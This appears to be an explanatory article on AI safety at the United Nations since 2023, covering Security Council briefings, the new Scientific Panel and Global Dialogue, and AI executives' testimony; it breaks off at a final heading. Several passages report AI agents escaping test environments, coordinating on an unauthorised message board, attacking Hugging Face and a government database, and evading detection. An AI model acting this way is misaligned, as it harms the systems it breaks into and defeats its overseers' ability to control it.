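# AI safety at the United Nations since 2023: what company leaders and governments have proposed and what came of it

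## What UN bodies can decide and what they can only say

Since 2023 the United Nations (UN) has been one of the places where governments, scientists and AI companies argue over the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence and what states should do about them. The UN has 193 member states and was founded in 1945 under a treaty called the Charter. The two UN organs that matter most for AI are the General Assembly, where every member state has one vote, and the Security Council, which has five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) and ten that the Assembly elects for two-year terms. The Charter gives the Council the main responsibility for international peace and security. The Council can also make decisions that every member state must carry out, a power over states that the Assembly lacks.

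Most of what these organs produce is not law, but news coverage tends not to distinguish between their products. A reader told that a chief executive "addresses the UN", a committee "backs" a text, or the UN "adopts" something could take any of these for law.

### Speeches and texts that bind nobody

A briefing to the Security Council has no legal force. Rule 39 of the Council's provisional rules of procedure lets members invite UN officials, or anyone else they consider competent, to supply information on a matter before them. Guests can speak but cannot vote or submit a draft, so the Council won't act on their ideas unless a state takes them up. The invitation itself is brief. In the official record of the UN Security Council's *9381st meeting* (2023), the British president invites Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, and Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences under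 Rule 39, then moves on to the agenda. Politicians who do not represent a state can be invited under the same rule. António Costa, President of the European Council, spoke under it in September 2025, according to the meeting page for the United Nations' *Artificial Intelligence and international peace and security* (2025).

In December 2015, for example, Nadia Murad, a Yazidi woman who had escaped from captivity under Islamic State, told the Security Council how the group trafficked women, but her testimony did not oblige any state to act.

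A draft that an Assembly committee has approved has slightly more standing. Most Assembly resolutions begin in one of six main committees, which also include all 193 member states; the First Committee handles disarmament and the Third handles human rights. An approved draft then goes to the plenary, the full Assembly, which votes some weeks later, and the vote count can change. In November 2007 the Third Committee approved a call for a moratorium on executions by 99 votes to 52, with 33 abstentions. The plenary adopted it in December by 104 to 54, with 29 abstentions. A November headline about an AI text in the First Committee therefore usually means that the committee has recommended a draft to the plenary, and the resolution would itself be only a recommendation if adopted.

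A General Assembly resolution on a matter such as AI is a recommendation and does not bind states. The best-known example is the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which the Assembly adopted in 1948 by 48 votes to none, with eight abstentions. Much of its content became binding as treaty law only through two covenants adopted in 1966, and only for the states that joined them. The Assembly does have authority over the UN's own affairs, including setting its budget and creating new bodies. In 2025 it used that authority to set up a scientific panel and a regular intergovernmental dialogue on AI, but it could not require any government to act on what either produced.

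To issue a presidential statement, the fifteen members of the Security Council negotiate a text until none of them objects, and the Council's president reads it out at a meeting. There is no vote, so any member, elected or permanent, can block a statement. On the day of Murad's testimony, the Council agreed a presidential statement condemning human trafficking in conflict. A presidential statement carries political weight because all fifteen governments have accepted its wording, but it is weaker than a Council resolution and creates no new legal duty. Assembly resolutions aren't binding either, so whether a presidential statement outranks one is more a political question than a legal one.

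When the Security Council's fifteen members cannot agree, some of them may issue their own statement. Pytlak reports in *The UN Security Council in the AI Era* that four members issued a joint statement on AI and international peace and security in late 2025. Such a statement is a political commitment only for the members that issue it.

### Treaties and Council decisions

A treaty is legally binding only on the states that join it. In July 2017, 122 states voted for the text of the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, and it entered into force in January 2021. No nuclear-armed state has joined, so none is required to disarm under it. A treaty on advanced AI would have the same problem if the countries where the leading companies work stayed out.

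Texts agreed at a treaty's meetings do not always have the treaty's legal force. Parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) discuss autonomous weapons and decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a new rule. In 2018 and 2019 they agreed on guiding principles for such weapons. Secretary-General António Guterres cited these principles to the Council in 2023 as an "entry point" for AI governance, but they are political commitments, not a new protocol to the convention.

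A binding Security Council decision applies to all 193 UN member states, including those that would never have signed a treaty to the same effect. A resolution on a matter of substance needs the votes of nine of the Council's fifteen members, and any permanent member can veto it by voting against it, though not by abstaining. Under Article 25 of the Charter, all UN members agree to carry out the Council's decisions, and under Article 103 their Charter obligations prevail over those in any other treaty.

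Whether a Security Council resolution binds states depends largely on its verb. Lawyers usually read a recommendation where the Council "calls upon" or "urges" states to act, and an obligation where it "decides" that they shall act, most often under Chapter VII of the Charter, which deals with threats to the peace. In Resolution 1540 of 2004, which is binding, the Council decided that every state shall adopt and enforce laws to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons from terrorists and other non-state actors.

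The Council's sanctions against Islamic State and Al-Qaida show what such decisions can mean in practice. States must freeze the assets of those on the sanctions list and stop them from travelling. The list held 252 individuals and 89 entities when the committee in charge reported on its work in 2025, according to the United Nations' *Terror Threat Becoming More Complex as Extremists Harness New Technologies*. The committee had approved 19 of 32 requests for exemption from the travel ban and none of the seven for exemption from the asset freeze. Briefings and presidential statements have no comparable system for putting them into effect.

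Because the Security Council's binding decisions impose duties on states, it would in practice have to oblige governments to restrain a frontier AI company, meaning one that builds the most capable general-purpose models. Such a resolution would also have to avoid a veto. In February 2022, Russia vetoed a resolution deploring its invasion of Ukraine, which eleven members had supported. The General Assembly passed a similar text days later by 141 votes to 5, but the war continued. China and the United States, the two dominant countries in AI, could each veto a resolution on the technology.

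Any permanent member of the Security Council can veto legislation on AI, but it cannot alone stop the Council from discussing AI, because the veto does not cover procedural matters such as holding a meeting.

### Misuse, loss of control and the Council's mandate

Two dangers recur in those talks. One is *misuse*, the deliberate use of an AI system to do harm. In 2023, Clark gave the example of a system that helps people understand biology and could therefore also help someone make a biological weapon.

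*Loss of control* is a situation in which an AI system acts against its developers' intentions and they cannot reliably stop or correct it. This could happen without anyone intending harm, because developers train these systems on data instead of writing out their behaviour line by line, and cannot fully predict what the systems will do. Clark compared this to building engines without understanding combustion. He was describing milder problems than loss of control, mainly new uses that developers had not foreseen and subtle faults found after release.

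Warnings to the Council have since become sharper. In September 2025, Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, told members that researchers still did not know how to design AI that would always follow instructions, and he named loss of human control as a risk, according to the United Nations' *‘Innovation Must Serve Humanity — Not Undermine It’, Cautions Secretary-General*. A year later, he said that some systems from leading companies had acted against instructions and tried to evade detection, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). He also warned that power could become concentrated even if an AI system does exactly what its owner wants.

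In July 2026 a swarm of AI agents (systems that carry out chains of actions on a computer by themselves) built by OpenAI broke out of their test environments. They coordinated through an unauthorised message board and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). The agents plainly went beyond what OpenAI intended. It is less clear from the event whether the developers also lacked any reliable means of stopping them, which is the other half of the definition. The UN's scientific panel said the incident gave no assurance that people can reliably keep such agents under control, as reported in Asharq Al-Awsat's *عمالقة الذكاء الاصطناعي يحذّرون من «أخطار وجودية»*, but this falls short of a finding that control has been lost.

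The misuse of AI is closely linked to the Security Council's existing work. The Council already works to keep biological weapons from terrorists, and resolution 1540 applies whatever tools the terrorists use. France, which called the Council's meeting of September 2026, argued that AI makes dual-use expertise, meaning knowledge with both peaceful and harmful uses, easier to obtain in the cyber, biological and chemical fields. Guterres had told the Council in 2023 that cyberattacks using AI were already hitting critical infrastructure and UN peacekeeping operations.

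The argument takes more steps when the risk is loss of control. A system built in one country can do damage in another without either government intending it, and the affected government may not know at first whether the damage was an accident or an attack. According to the Center on International Cooperation, Australia's prime minister disclosed on the day of the September 2026 meeting that an OpenAI agent had accessed a government health statistics database. Bengio told the Council that none of its members could contain the threat alone, according to The Korea Times' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026).

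The Charter lets the Security Council decide what counts as a threat to the peace, and the threat need not be military or intended. In September 2014, the Council determined that the Ebola outbreak in West Africa was a threat to international peace and security. It could decide on similar grounds that an AI system that accidentally spread harm across borders was such a threat.

Russia's deputy ambassador, Dmitry Polyanskiy, questioned in July 2023 whether the Security Council should discuss AI at all. He said the subject needed a professional, scientific discussion that could take several years and had already begun on specialised platforms, according to ThePrint's *UN Security Council holds first meeting to address risks of artificial intelligence*. Russia was still calling the Council's work duplicative at a debate in September 2025, according to the Stimson Center, a research institute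 in Washington. Speakers at that debate discussed disinformation, cyberattacks, autonomous weapons and many other topics, and the institute's analysts thought the Council would have to narrow its focus to take the subject further.

Russia's objection seems stronger against the Council writing rules for AI than against the Council hearing about the dangers. At least one host has largely conceded the point about writing rules. Yeni Şafak's *Latvia sets AI focus for first-ever UN Security Council presidency* reports that Latvia's ambassador, Sanita Pavluta-Deslandes, said before the country's November 2026 presidency that the Council did not intend to create a global regulatory framework for AI and that this task remained with the General Assembly.

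### The Council's meetings on AI

The Security Council usually meets on AI because the state holding its presidency wants to. The presidency rotates monthly among members in English alphabetical order. Fakti.bg's *Historic moment for Latvia* (2026) reports that about nine-tenths of the agenda is fixed and that the presiding state may add one or two sessions on a subject of its choice. The monitoring organisation Security Council Report described the first AI meeting as a "signature event" of the British presidency (*Artificial Intelligence*, 2023) and used the same phrase for South Korea's meeting (*High-Level Open Debate on Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). A meeting on AI therefore shows that one government is interested, but it is little evidence of what the other fourteen members would accept.

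Council meetings also differ in format. At a briefing, the invited guests and the Council's members speak. An open debate also admits states from outside the Council, and the September 2025 debate ran into a second day to fit them in. Representatives of 85 states attended the November 2026 debate, according to VietnamPlus' *Việt Nam kêu gọi phát huy vai trò của công nghệ* (2026). That debate covered autonomous and uncrewed technologies as well as AI. The September 2026 meeting was the Council's first to focus on safety risks from increasingly capable AI, including loss of control.

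The table covers formal meetings with AI as a main subject. It leaves out members' informal meetings and sessions on wider themes, such as Switzerland's October 2024 session on scientific developments. It does not count Guterres as an outside briefer because he is a UN official, but it does include Bengio for 2026, although he was by then co-chair of the UN's scientific panel.

| Date | Presidency | Outside briefers |
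|---|---|---|
| 18 July 2023 | United Kingdom | Jack Clark (Anthropic); Yi Zeng (Chinese Academy of Sciences) |
| 19 December 2024 | United States | Fei-Fei Li (Stanford University); Yann LeCun (Meta) |
| 24 September 2025, resumed 25 September | South Korea | Yoshua Bengio (Université de Montréal and LawZero); Yejin Choi (Stanford University) |
| 23 September 2026 | France | Yoshua Bengio (UN scientific panel); Sam Altman (OpenAI); Dario Amodei (Anthropic); Clément Delangue (Hugging Face) |
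| 24 November 2026 | Latvia | Mirjana Spoljaric (International Committee of the Red Cross); Jenna Russo (International Peace Institute); Frederick Humphries (Microsoft) |

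## The Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue, from proposal to first session

In 2025 the General Assembly set up two AI bodies, neither of which can make rules. Both have a regular schedule, unlike the Security Council's meetings on AI. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the Scientific Panel) consists of 40 experts who assess evidence for governments. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a yearly meeting of governments, companies, researchers and civil society groups. It was first held in Geneva in July 2026.

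Guterres had raised stronger options in July 2023, when he told the Council that he welcomed calls for a new UN entity on AI. He named three possible models: the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites; the International Civil Aviation Organization, which sets standards for air travel; and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which reviews research. So far only the IPCC has a counterpart for AI.

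### How the proposals became a resolution

In October 2023 Guterres appointed the High-Level Advisory Body on AI, 39 experts from governments, companies, universities and civil society, to propose international arrangements for the technology. One worry was how few countries had a say. Fudan University's *First Report of the UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI Released* (2026) cites UN figures that 118 countries took part in none of the influential international processes on AI governance.

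The Advisory Body's final report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (September 2024), recommended a scientific panel, a policy dialogue and other measures, such as a global fund to help poorer countries build AI capacity. It also considered an international AI agency with powers to monitor, verify and enforce, but declined to recommend one at that stage. It said governments might need such an agency if the risks became more serious and more concentrated. Current calls for an AI agency on the nuclear model therefore go further than the report's recommendations.

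Member states took up the panel and the dialogue within days. On 22 September 2024, at the UN's Summit of the Future in New York, they adopted the Global Digital Compact, a set of commitments on digital technology annexed to the Pact for the Future. Most of the Compact consists of recommendations, but the General Assembly could create the two bodies itself. The Compact did not specify the Panel's size or what the Dialogue would produce.

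Costa Rica and Spain led the negotiations on those details. They circulated a first draft in March 2025 and four revisions by mid-July, and on 26 August the Assembly adopted the result as resolution 79/325. The UN digital library's entry for *Terms of reference and modalities* (UN General Assembly, 2025) shows that the Assembly adopted it without a vote. This means only that no state insisted on a vote, which is weaker evidence of support than a unanimous vote would be.

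The Dialogue's intended outcome was contentious, and it became weaker with each late draft. CADE, a civil society project on digital policy, describes the changes in *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue* (2025). In the June draft, the expected outcome was a General Assembly resolution on AI governance. The July draft replaced this with a declaration that governments would negotiate. Under the final text, the chairs of the second session hold consultations so that governments can "agree on common understandings", a phrase with no fixed meaning in UN practice.

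### The Panel's members, rules and money

The UN General Assembly resolution *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025) sets the Panel at 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. The Secretary-General launches an open call and proposes a list of candidates, and the Assembly appoints the members. He must weigh expertise, geography, gender and countries' levels of technological development, and give "due consideration" to government nominees. No more than two members may share a nationality or an affiliation, and UN employees cannot serve. The members elect two co-chairs, one from a developed and one from a developing country.

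More than 2,600 people were candidates, according to a notice the UN (2026) issued before the Geneva session. In February 2026, the Assembly approved Guterres's list of 40 by 117 votes to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted against, Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and the other 72 member states cast no recorded vote. The United States, which had let the resolution creating the Panel pass without a vote six months earlier, called the body an overreach of the UN's mandate. The Panel's members later elected Bengio and Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines, as co-chairs.

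The conflict-of-interest rules rely on disclosure. Candidates must declare any financial, professional or personal interest that might affect their impartiality, and members must keep their declarations up to date. The resolution does not disqualify anyone for what they declare or require the UN to publish the declarations. This matters because much of the expertise is in or near the industry. One of the two Chinese members, Jian Wang, founded Alibaba Cloud, the computing arm of a company that builds AI models, and now directs a research laboratory. Barring everyone with such a history would exclude people who know how the systems work, but if outsiders cannot read the declarations, they have little reason for confidence in members' impartiality. Jason Tucker, Virginia Dignum and colleagues argued in the magazine *Tech Policy Press* in July 2026 that the Panel's first report did not establish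 its independence.

The Panel's task is to synthesise and analyse existing research. The resolution gives it no laboratory and no power to obtain information from companies, so it depends on what developers, academics and government institutes choose to publish. This is a serious limit for the most capable models, because their developers know far more about them than anyone else does.

The Panel also may not tell governments what to do, as its annual report must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". In July 2026 the co-chairs declined to make policy recommendations on the ground that these would politicise the evidence, according to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026). Fudan University nonetheless reads the same report as pointing to a need for continuous monitoring, incident reporting and more testing by independent third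 parties, which a minister could easily turn into policy.

The Assembly notes in the resolution's preamble that the work of the Panel and the Dialogue is limited to "the non-military domain". The wording had hardly changed since the draft of 17 July, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of Reference and Modalities* (2025). Preambles usually carry less weight than numbered paragraphs, but the Panel has treated this one as a firm boundary and left military AI and autonomous weapons out of its first report. Since the exclusion depends on a system's purpose, both bodies can still consider much that worries the Security Council. For example, a commercial model that helps someone design a pathogen is a civilian product, and security is one of the seven domains the Panel covers.

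The Assembly granted no new budget for the Panel and the Dialogue, so the Secretary-General must provide staff support within existing resources. States, companies, banks and foundations may add voluntary contributions, which must be public. According to Fudan University, the donors named in the first report include the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network, a foundation. Nothing in the resolution would stop an AI developer from helping to pay for a body that assesses its products. The safeguard is disclosure, which would at least let governments discount the Panel's findings if they thought a donor had bought influence.

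### How the Panel differs from the climate panel

Soumya Swaminathan, the former chief scientist of the World Health Organization, compared the new Panel to the IPCC at a February 2026 discussion, according to Digital Watch's *Why science metters in global AI governance* (2026). Both bodies review other people's research and must inform policy without prescribing it, but they differ in who approves the text and how often they report.

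The IPCC's members are 195 states, whose delegates approve the summary for policymakers of each major report line by line, by consensus, with the scientific authors in the room. This lets governments remove what they dislike. At a session in Berlin in April 2014, they cut several figures that grouped countries' emissions by income from the summary on reducing emissions, although the material stayed in the underlying report. But a government that has approved a summary this way cannot easily disown it later, and negotiators at climate talks rely on that.

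Resolution 79/325 gives governments no role in approving the Panel's annual report. This protects the science from government editing but also makes it easier for governments to ignore. The Panel's co-chairs present the report at the Dialogue and meet the Assembly up to twice a year "to hear views". The Assembly can still influence the Panel by appointing its members and revisiting its terms of reference in 2027.

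The AI Panel must report every year, whereas the IPCC publishes a full assessment every five to seven years, with special reports in between. The Panel delivered a preliminary report on 1 July 2026, less than five months after the vote on its members, and its first comprehensive report is due in 2027, according to the UN (2026). Shorter briefs in between cover subjects such as child safety and the environment. A yearly cycle may still be slow. According to the preliminary report, the length of the software tasks that AI agents can complete doubles roughly every four to seven months, which would mean about two to three doublings between annual reports.

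At the February discussion, Bengio also said that AI researchers agree on less than climate scientists do, and often disagree even about how to interpret existing results. He compared the gravest AI risks to climate tipping points, where past evidence cannot show whether the event will happen but the possible damage is too large for governments to ignore. If he is right, the Panel will often have to report disagreement, which is harder to turn into policy than a consensus estimate of warming. Such disagreement may also be a reason not to require governments to approve the Panel's reports line by line, since they could use any open dispute among scientists as grounds for deleting a passage.

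### The Geneva session of July 2026

The Dialogue's mandate is broad and leans towards development. The resolution makes it a platform for discussing cooperation and sharing good practice, to help AI serve the UN's development goals and to close digital divides. The listed subjects include safe systems, human oversight, human rights and open-source models. Loss of control is not listed by name, though a government could raise it under safety or oversight.

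The President of the General Assembly appoints two co-chairs for each session, again one from a developed country and one from a developing country. The 2026 co-chairs were Egriselda López of El Salvador and Rein Tammsaar of Estonia. Their six months of consultations drew more than 1,500 written submissions, which showed a division over priorities that continued throughout the event. Governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, which means helping countries develop and manage AI themselves. Most other groups put safety first, according to *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026), a UN release republished by EIN Presswire.

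Delegations from 163 countries came to Geneva on 6 and 7 July, with more than 60 ministers and over 3,000 participants in all, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. Other counts differ widely. *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit* (2026), from the European Union's diplomatic service (EEAS), gives more than 170 countries and 4,200 participants. The Global Network Initiative's *Reflections on the Inaugural UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026), an account of a side meeting with the co-chairs, gives 2,200 participants from over 100 countries. All 193 member states were invited, but by the UN's own count about thirty sent no delegation, so it is inaccurate to describe the event as one where all 193 sat at the same table.

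The Panel presented its report on the first day, and participants then discussed four thematic clusters that the organisers had drawn from the resolution's list of subjects. *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, a page from the UN's digital technology office (ODET), lists four areas of "emerging convergence" that the co-chairs observed in their summary. The table places each area beside the cluster it fits best.

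| Thematic cluster | Subjects from the resolution | Nearest area of convergence in the summary |
|---|---|---|
| AI opportunities and implications | Social, economic, ethical, cultural, linguistic and technical effects | AI can serve development if countries weigh its risks and build capacity as well as access |
| Bridging AI divides | Capacity gaps; open-source software, data and models | Unequal computing power, data and skills shape who benefits, so investment and cooperation are essential |
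| Safe, secure and trustworthy AI | Safe systems; compatibility between countries' approaches to governance | Nobody can govern AI alone, and cooperation should make approaches inclusive and compatible |
| Human rights | Rights, transparency, accountability and human oversight | Human rights, and the protection of children in particular, matter at every stage of an AI system's life |

The cluster in the third row combined two subjects, the safety of AI systems and the compatibility of national rules, but the convergence covers only compatibility. Most groups outside government had ranked safety first, yet none of the four areas concerns how to test advanced models, when to stop releasing them or what to do if one escapes its developers' control. The four areas also contain no prohibitions. Civil society coalitions had wanted the summary to include prohibitions on, among other things, biometric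 mass surveillance, social scoring and AI that increases chemical, biological or nuclear threats, according to CADE's *Civil society read‑out report on inaugural United Nations Global Dialogue*.

It is also hard to call human rights an area of convergence. EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), an analysis by three legal scholars, compared the national and group statements. The European Union, Australia and Uruguay referred explicitly to international human rights law. The statements of Japan, Türkiye and the Group of 77 and China, the main negotiating bloc of developing countries and the largest bloc in the room, did not mention human rights. The analysis concludes that a rights-based approach divides states. Silence in a short speech is weak evidence of opposition, however, especially as all these governments had let through a resolution that lists human rights among the Dialogue's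 subjects.

The co-chairs could call it one because the summary is their own text. The resolution asks them to draft it but does not ask governments to approve it. No delegation negotiated the wording, so a government that dislikes a passage can say it never agreed to it. The summary therefore has less standing than even a presidential statement of the Security Council. The 18-page document came out on 8 September 2026, two months after the session, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026).

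The co-chairs wrote that views still differ on the "scope, priorities and institutional forms of AI governance", as quoted in the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026). Governments would have to settle all three before they could negotiate an agreement.

### What is settled for New York in 2027

The second session will take place in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, alongside an existing UN forum on science and technology for development. On 16 October 2026 the President of the General Assembly appointed its co-chairs, Mutryce Agatha Williams of Saint Kitts and Nevis and Jihoon Cha of South Korea, according to the UN's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. The Panel's next annual report will inform the discussion.

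Williams and Cha have a harder job than their predecessors. The resolution required López and Tammsaar to choose topics and write a summary. The new co-chairs must do the same and also hold the consultations on common understandings about priority areas for international AI governance. The result will feed into a high-level review of the Global Digital Compact in September 2027. The resolution does not define a common understanding or specify whether every state must accept one, so the co-chairs could produce a short list of agreed priorities or just another summary.

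The review will also decide how long the Dialogue lasts. Tanner and colleagues report that participants at a closed discussion said the Dialogue had a mandate to meet only once more, while the Panel had three years. The resolution, however, sets no end date for the Dialogue. It convenes the Dialogue "annually" but names venues only for 2026 and 2027, and it lets the Assembly reconsider the terms of both bodies at the review. The Panel is therefore less secure than its members' three-year terms suggest. States have also stopped agreeing about the two bodies without a vote. They divided over the Panel's membership in February 2026, and an Assembly committee voted on both bodies that November.

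### Whether the Dialogue only talks

The most common complaint about the Dialogue is that it produces only discussion. In January 2026, before it met, the Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026) warned organisers against two days of scripted national statements. Afterwards, some participants in the closed discussion called the Geneva exchanges abstract and high-level. *First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026), a statement by the South Centre, an intergovernmental organisation of developing countries, called for commitments to be implemented, with financing and measurable progress.

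The critics are right about outcomes. The Geneva session's only formal product was a non-binding summary. Smaller groups of countries signed texts on AI that summer. According to Tanner and colleagues, 29 countries signed an agreement to establish a World AI Cooperation Organization, which China had proposed, and the United States and 34 other countries signed a joint statement favouring AI-driven growth. Neither text was about restraining dangerous systems, but both show that governments could sign something on AI when they wanted to.

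The summary's convergences also add little to what governments had already accepted. The first repeats, almost word for word, the resolution's phrase about "social, economic, ethical, cultural, linguistic and technical" implications. The 2025 resolution also covered capacity gaps, human rights and compatible approaches. The clearest addition is the protection of children, which the resolution does not mention. Guterres proposed a child safety pledge in Geneva, and leaders of the G7 group of rich democracies had made commitments on the same subject in June. If the Dialogue produces a shared commitment on harm from AI, child protection is a likely place to start.

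In response to part of this criticism, supporters of the Dialogue reasonably argue that the forum shouldn't be blamed for lacking stronger outcomes, because the resolution set it up for discussion and governments themselves removed those outcomes from the drafts. Their larger argument is about who takes part, since countries with advanced AI industries have shaped most of the existing rules while the countries most exposed to the consequences have had the least say. More than one participant in the closed discussion saw Geneva as the first real chance for developing countries to influence AI governance. Others thought the Panel's report had widened the UN's debate beyond capacity-building to include safety and security. More than 500 of the written submissions had asked for the process to continue.

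The claim about participation is well supported, since a meeting with 163 delegations includes governments that a G7 summit does not. There is also some sign that their presence affected the outcome, since capacity-building, which governments had ranked first, appears throughout the areas of convergence. The claim about safety is weaker. The Panel raised the subject with ministers, but the areas of convergence show no agreement on what to do about it.

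The forum may therefore be useful for some purposes and of little use for others. The legal scholars at EJIL: Talk! think access to AI technology is the one theme that could produce commitments, because it suits the UN's development work and came up repeatedly in the statements. They found very little in those statements about which forum should keep AI development from becoming a risk to peace or security. The Center on International Cooperation traces the problem to the Dialogue's main strength, its inclusiveness, which gives it legitimacy but makes it hard to agree on more than the least that all members will accept.

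The consultations before May 2027 will be a fairer test than Geneva was, because this time the resolution directs governments to agree on a common understanding. If that understanding included even one safety measure, such as reporting serious AI incidents to other governments, it would go beyond anything in the four convergences. If governments produced only another list of shared concerns, participation would remain supporters' main argument when the Assembly decides whether to continue the Dialogue.

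## What AI company executives have asked the Security Council to do

Six people from five AI companies have briefed the Security Council at its formal meetings on AI since 2023, and their requests have become more specific. In July 2023, Jack Clark of Anthropic asked governments to learn how to test AI systems. In September 2026, the chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic asked for common international standards and a system for reporting accidents. Anthropic's chief executive also asked for a ban on one use of AI. By then, both companies' systems had got into other organisations' computers.

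### Testing and open models, 2023 and 2024

Clark spoke on 18 July 2023. According to ThePrint, James Cleverly, then Britain's foreign secretary, chaired the meeting. The official record shows that Clark mainly argued that governments cannot leave the development of AI to private companies alone. He said only companies had the computers, data and money to build the most advanced systems, so a few competing firms would decide how the technology developed. Lederer (2023), in *Exec tells first UN council meeting that big tech can’t be trusted*, reported this as a warning that big technology companies cannot guarantee the safety of systems prone to "chaotic or unpredictable behavior".

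Clark asked governments to invest in testing AI systems. A government cannot enforce a rule unless it can tell whether a company's system breaks it, and in 2023 there were no agreed methods for testing the most advanced systems for misuse or safety flaws. Companies therefore knew far more about these systems than the officials they dealt with. Clark argued that sensible regulation has to start with the ability to check a system for a particular capability or fault, and that ambitious policies without such checks would fail. He also said that governments that did not invest in testing risked regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control over the rules meant to restrain it.

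Testing AI models requires expertise and access, and few governments had either in July 2023. To find out whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, for example, a government needs biologists who can recognise a dangerous answer, engineers who can draw out the model's full capabilities, and access to the model, preferably before its release. Britain and the United States announced institutes for such work in November 2023, so national governments acting on their own, rather than the Council, partly met Clark's request.

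Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, briefed the Council on 19 December 2024. Guterres had opened that meeting by repeating his warning that technology would never again move as slowly as today, according to a United Nations transcript. LeCun was calmer, expecting AI to surpass human intellectual abilities eventually but not soon, and people to stay in charge of it.

LeCun mainly wanted support for open models, which anyone can download, run and modify. He thought people everywhere would come to rely on AI for much of their information, and that a few companies in one or two countries should not build all the systems they used. He asked governments and companies to cooperate on models trained with material from many regions and languages, and to keep regulation from getting in the way. His employer, Meta, was already giving away its Llama models, which put pressure on competitors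 that charged for theirs, so the policy he recommended was also Meta's business strategy. His request was closer to what developing countries would later seek in Geneva than to any proposal for preventing catastrophe.

When the Council returned to the subject in September 2025, Security Council Report listed no company executive among the expected briefers.

### The meeting of 23 September 2026

France called the meeting during the General Assembly's annual gathering of world leaders, and its foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, chaired it. Bengio spoke first, followed by Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face. Altman attended in person, Amodei appeared by video, and Delangue spoke over what Borenstein and Peltz (2026), in *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council*, called a glitchy remote connection.

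The executives asked for international rules a day after Donald Trump told the General Assembly that the United States rejected any global scheme to control AI. His science adviser repeated the point to the Council after they had spoken. According to RMF24's *Bez porozumienia ws. AI na szczycie ONZ*, the meeting ended without an international agreement or a common limit on the pace of development. Neither was likely, because the meeting was a briefing.

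The session was urgent because OpenAI agents that had escaped an internal test attacked Hugging Face in July. Hugging Face reconstructed the attack and counted about 17,600 actions by the agents over five days, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*.

OpenAI confirmed that its agents were also involved in an incident in May at RubyGems, a service that distributes code to programmers. Anthropic reported four cases in which its Claude models had reached real outside systems during tests. Altman and Amodei therefore came to the Council both as experts on a danger and as heads of the companies responsible for recent examples of it. One of these incidents had harmed Delangue's company.

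### How the three executives described the danger

Altman said the two main dangers are that people lose control of the future to AI and that AI puts too much power in too few hands. Bengio had named three dangers, and Altman said he largely agreed with him, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down*. On the concentration of power, Altman said that no person, country or company, including his own, should be able to use the most powerful models to impose its worldview on others.

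Altman also said that no level of catastrophic risk from AI is acceptable, whether people put it at 10% or 0.1%. If the catastrophe would kill everyone, even a 0.1% chance amounts to about eight million expected deaths. Taken literally, his standard would stop the development of advanced AI, because nobody can show that a new system carries no risk. He went on to propose a weaker test, under which companies should not train a model unless they can make a strong case that it will stay under human control. A strong case can still be wrong, so his two statements are consistent only if "no acceptable risk" is the goal and the strong case is the rule companies follow in practice.

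According to The Journal's *‘We will slow down as much as necessary’*, he described a "middle path" for OpenAI that avoids both blind optimism and "doomerism". He also complained that some people who build AI talk about it in terms that sound like bad science fiction.

Amodei's two risks were misuse, such as bioterrorism, and the loss of control over models that advance faster than their developers can manage. Clark had described two very similar problems to the Council three years earlier, but Amodei differed on how soon they would become severe. He said AI could barely write a line of code four years before and now wrote most of the code at Anthropic. If progress continued, he expected AI to amount to what he calls a country of geniuses in a data centre within one or two years, or perhaps less, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Dario Amodei asks UN Security Council to back a ban*. He called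 AI the most important security issue in the world and said the Council should consider these risks, not just economics or technology ministries.

Amodei's argument relies heavily on that forecast. If such systems were twenty years away, governments would have time to negotiate a general treaty and build an agency to supervise it. On his timetable they don't, which is a reason to begin with something small. But the forecast comes from a company that is raising and earning money based on it, and a listener who doubts it could still accept his requests without agreeing that they are urgent.

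Delangue, who heads the company the agents had attacked, disagreed with the other two about the main danger. He said the biggest risk was the "asymmetry of powerful AI" rather than powerful AI itself, according to dpa-AFX's *OpenAI, Anthropic Chiefs Brief Security Council On AI Concerns* (2026). By this he meant that attackers could have better systems than defenders, and that a handful of companies and countries could have far better ones than the rest. He also criticised "fear-based narratives" and descriptions that treat AI systems as people.

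His evidence was that Hugging Face had relied on a Chinese AI model to fight off the attack because it had fewer restrictions than comparable American models, according to The Indian Express's *AI leaders warn UN of security risks* (2026). Developers often train commercial models to refuse requests that look like hacking. Those models may also refuse to help someone investigating an intrusion, who has to ask about malicious code and weaknesses in computer systems just as an attacker would.

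The example supports Delangue's point that defenders need capable tools they can use freely. It doesn't show that looser restrictions make the world safer overall, since an attacker could have used the same Chinese model for the same reason. Whether attackers or defenders gain more probably depends on the kind of attack. A company can fix its software within hours of learning about a weakness, but no government can vaccinate a population that quickly against a new pathogen. Amodei was mostly worried about biology and Delangue about cyberattacks, which may explain part of their disagreement.

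### What they asked for

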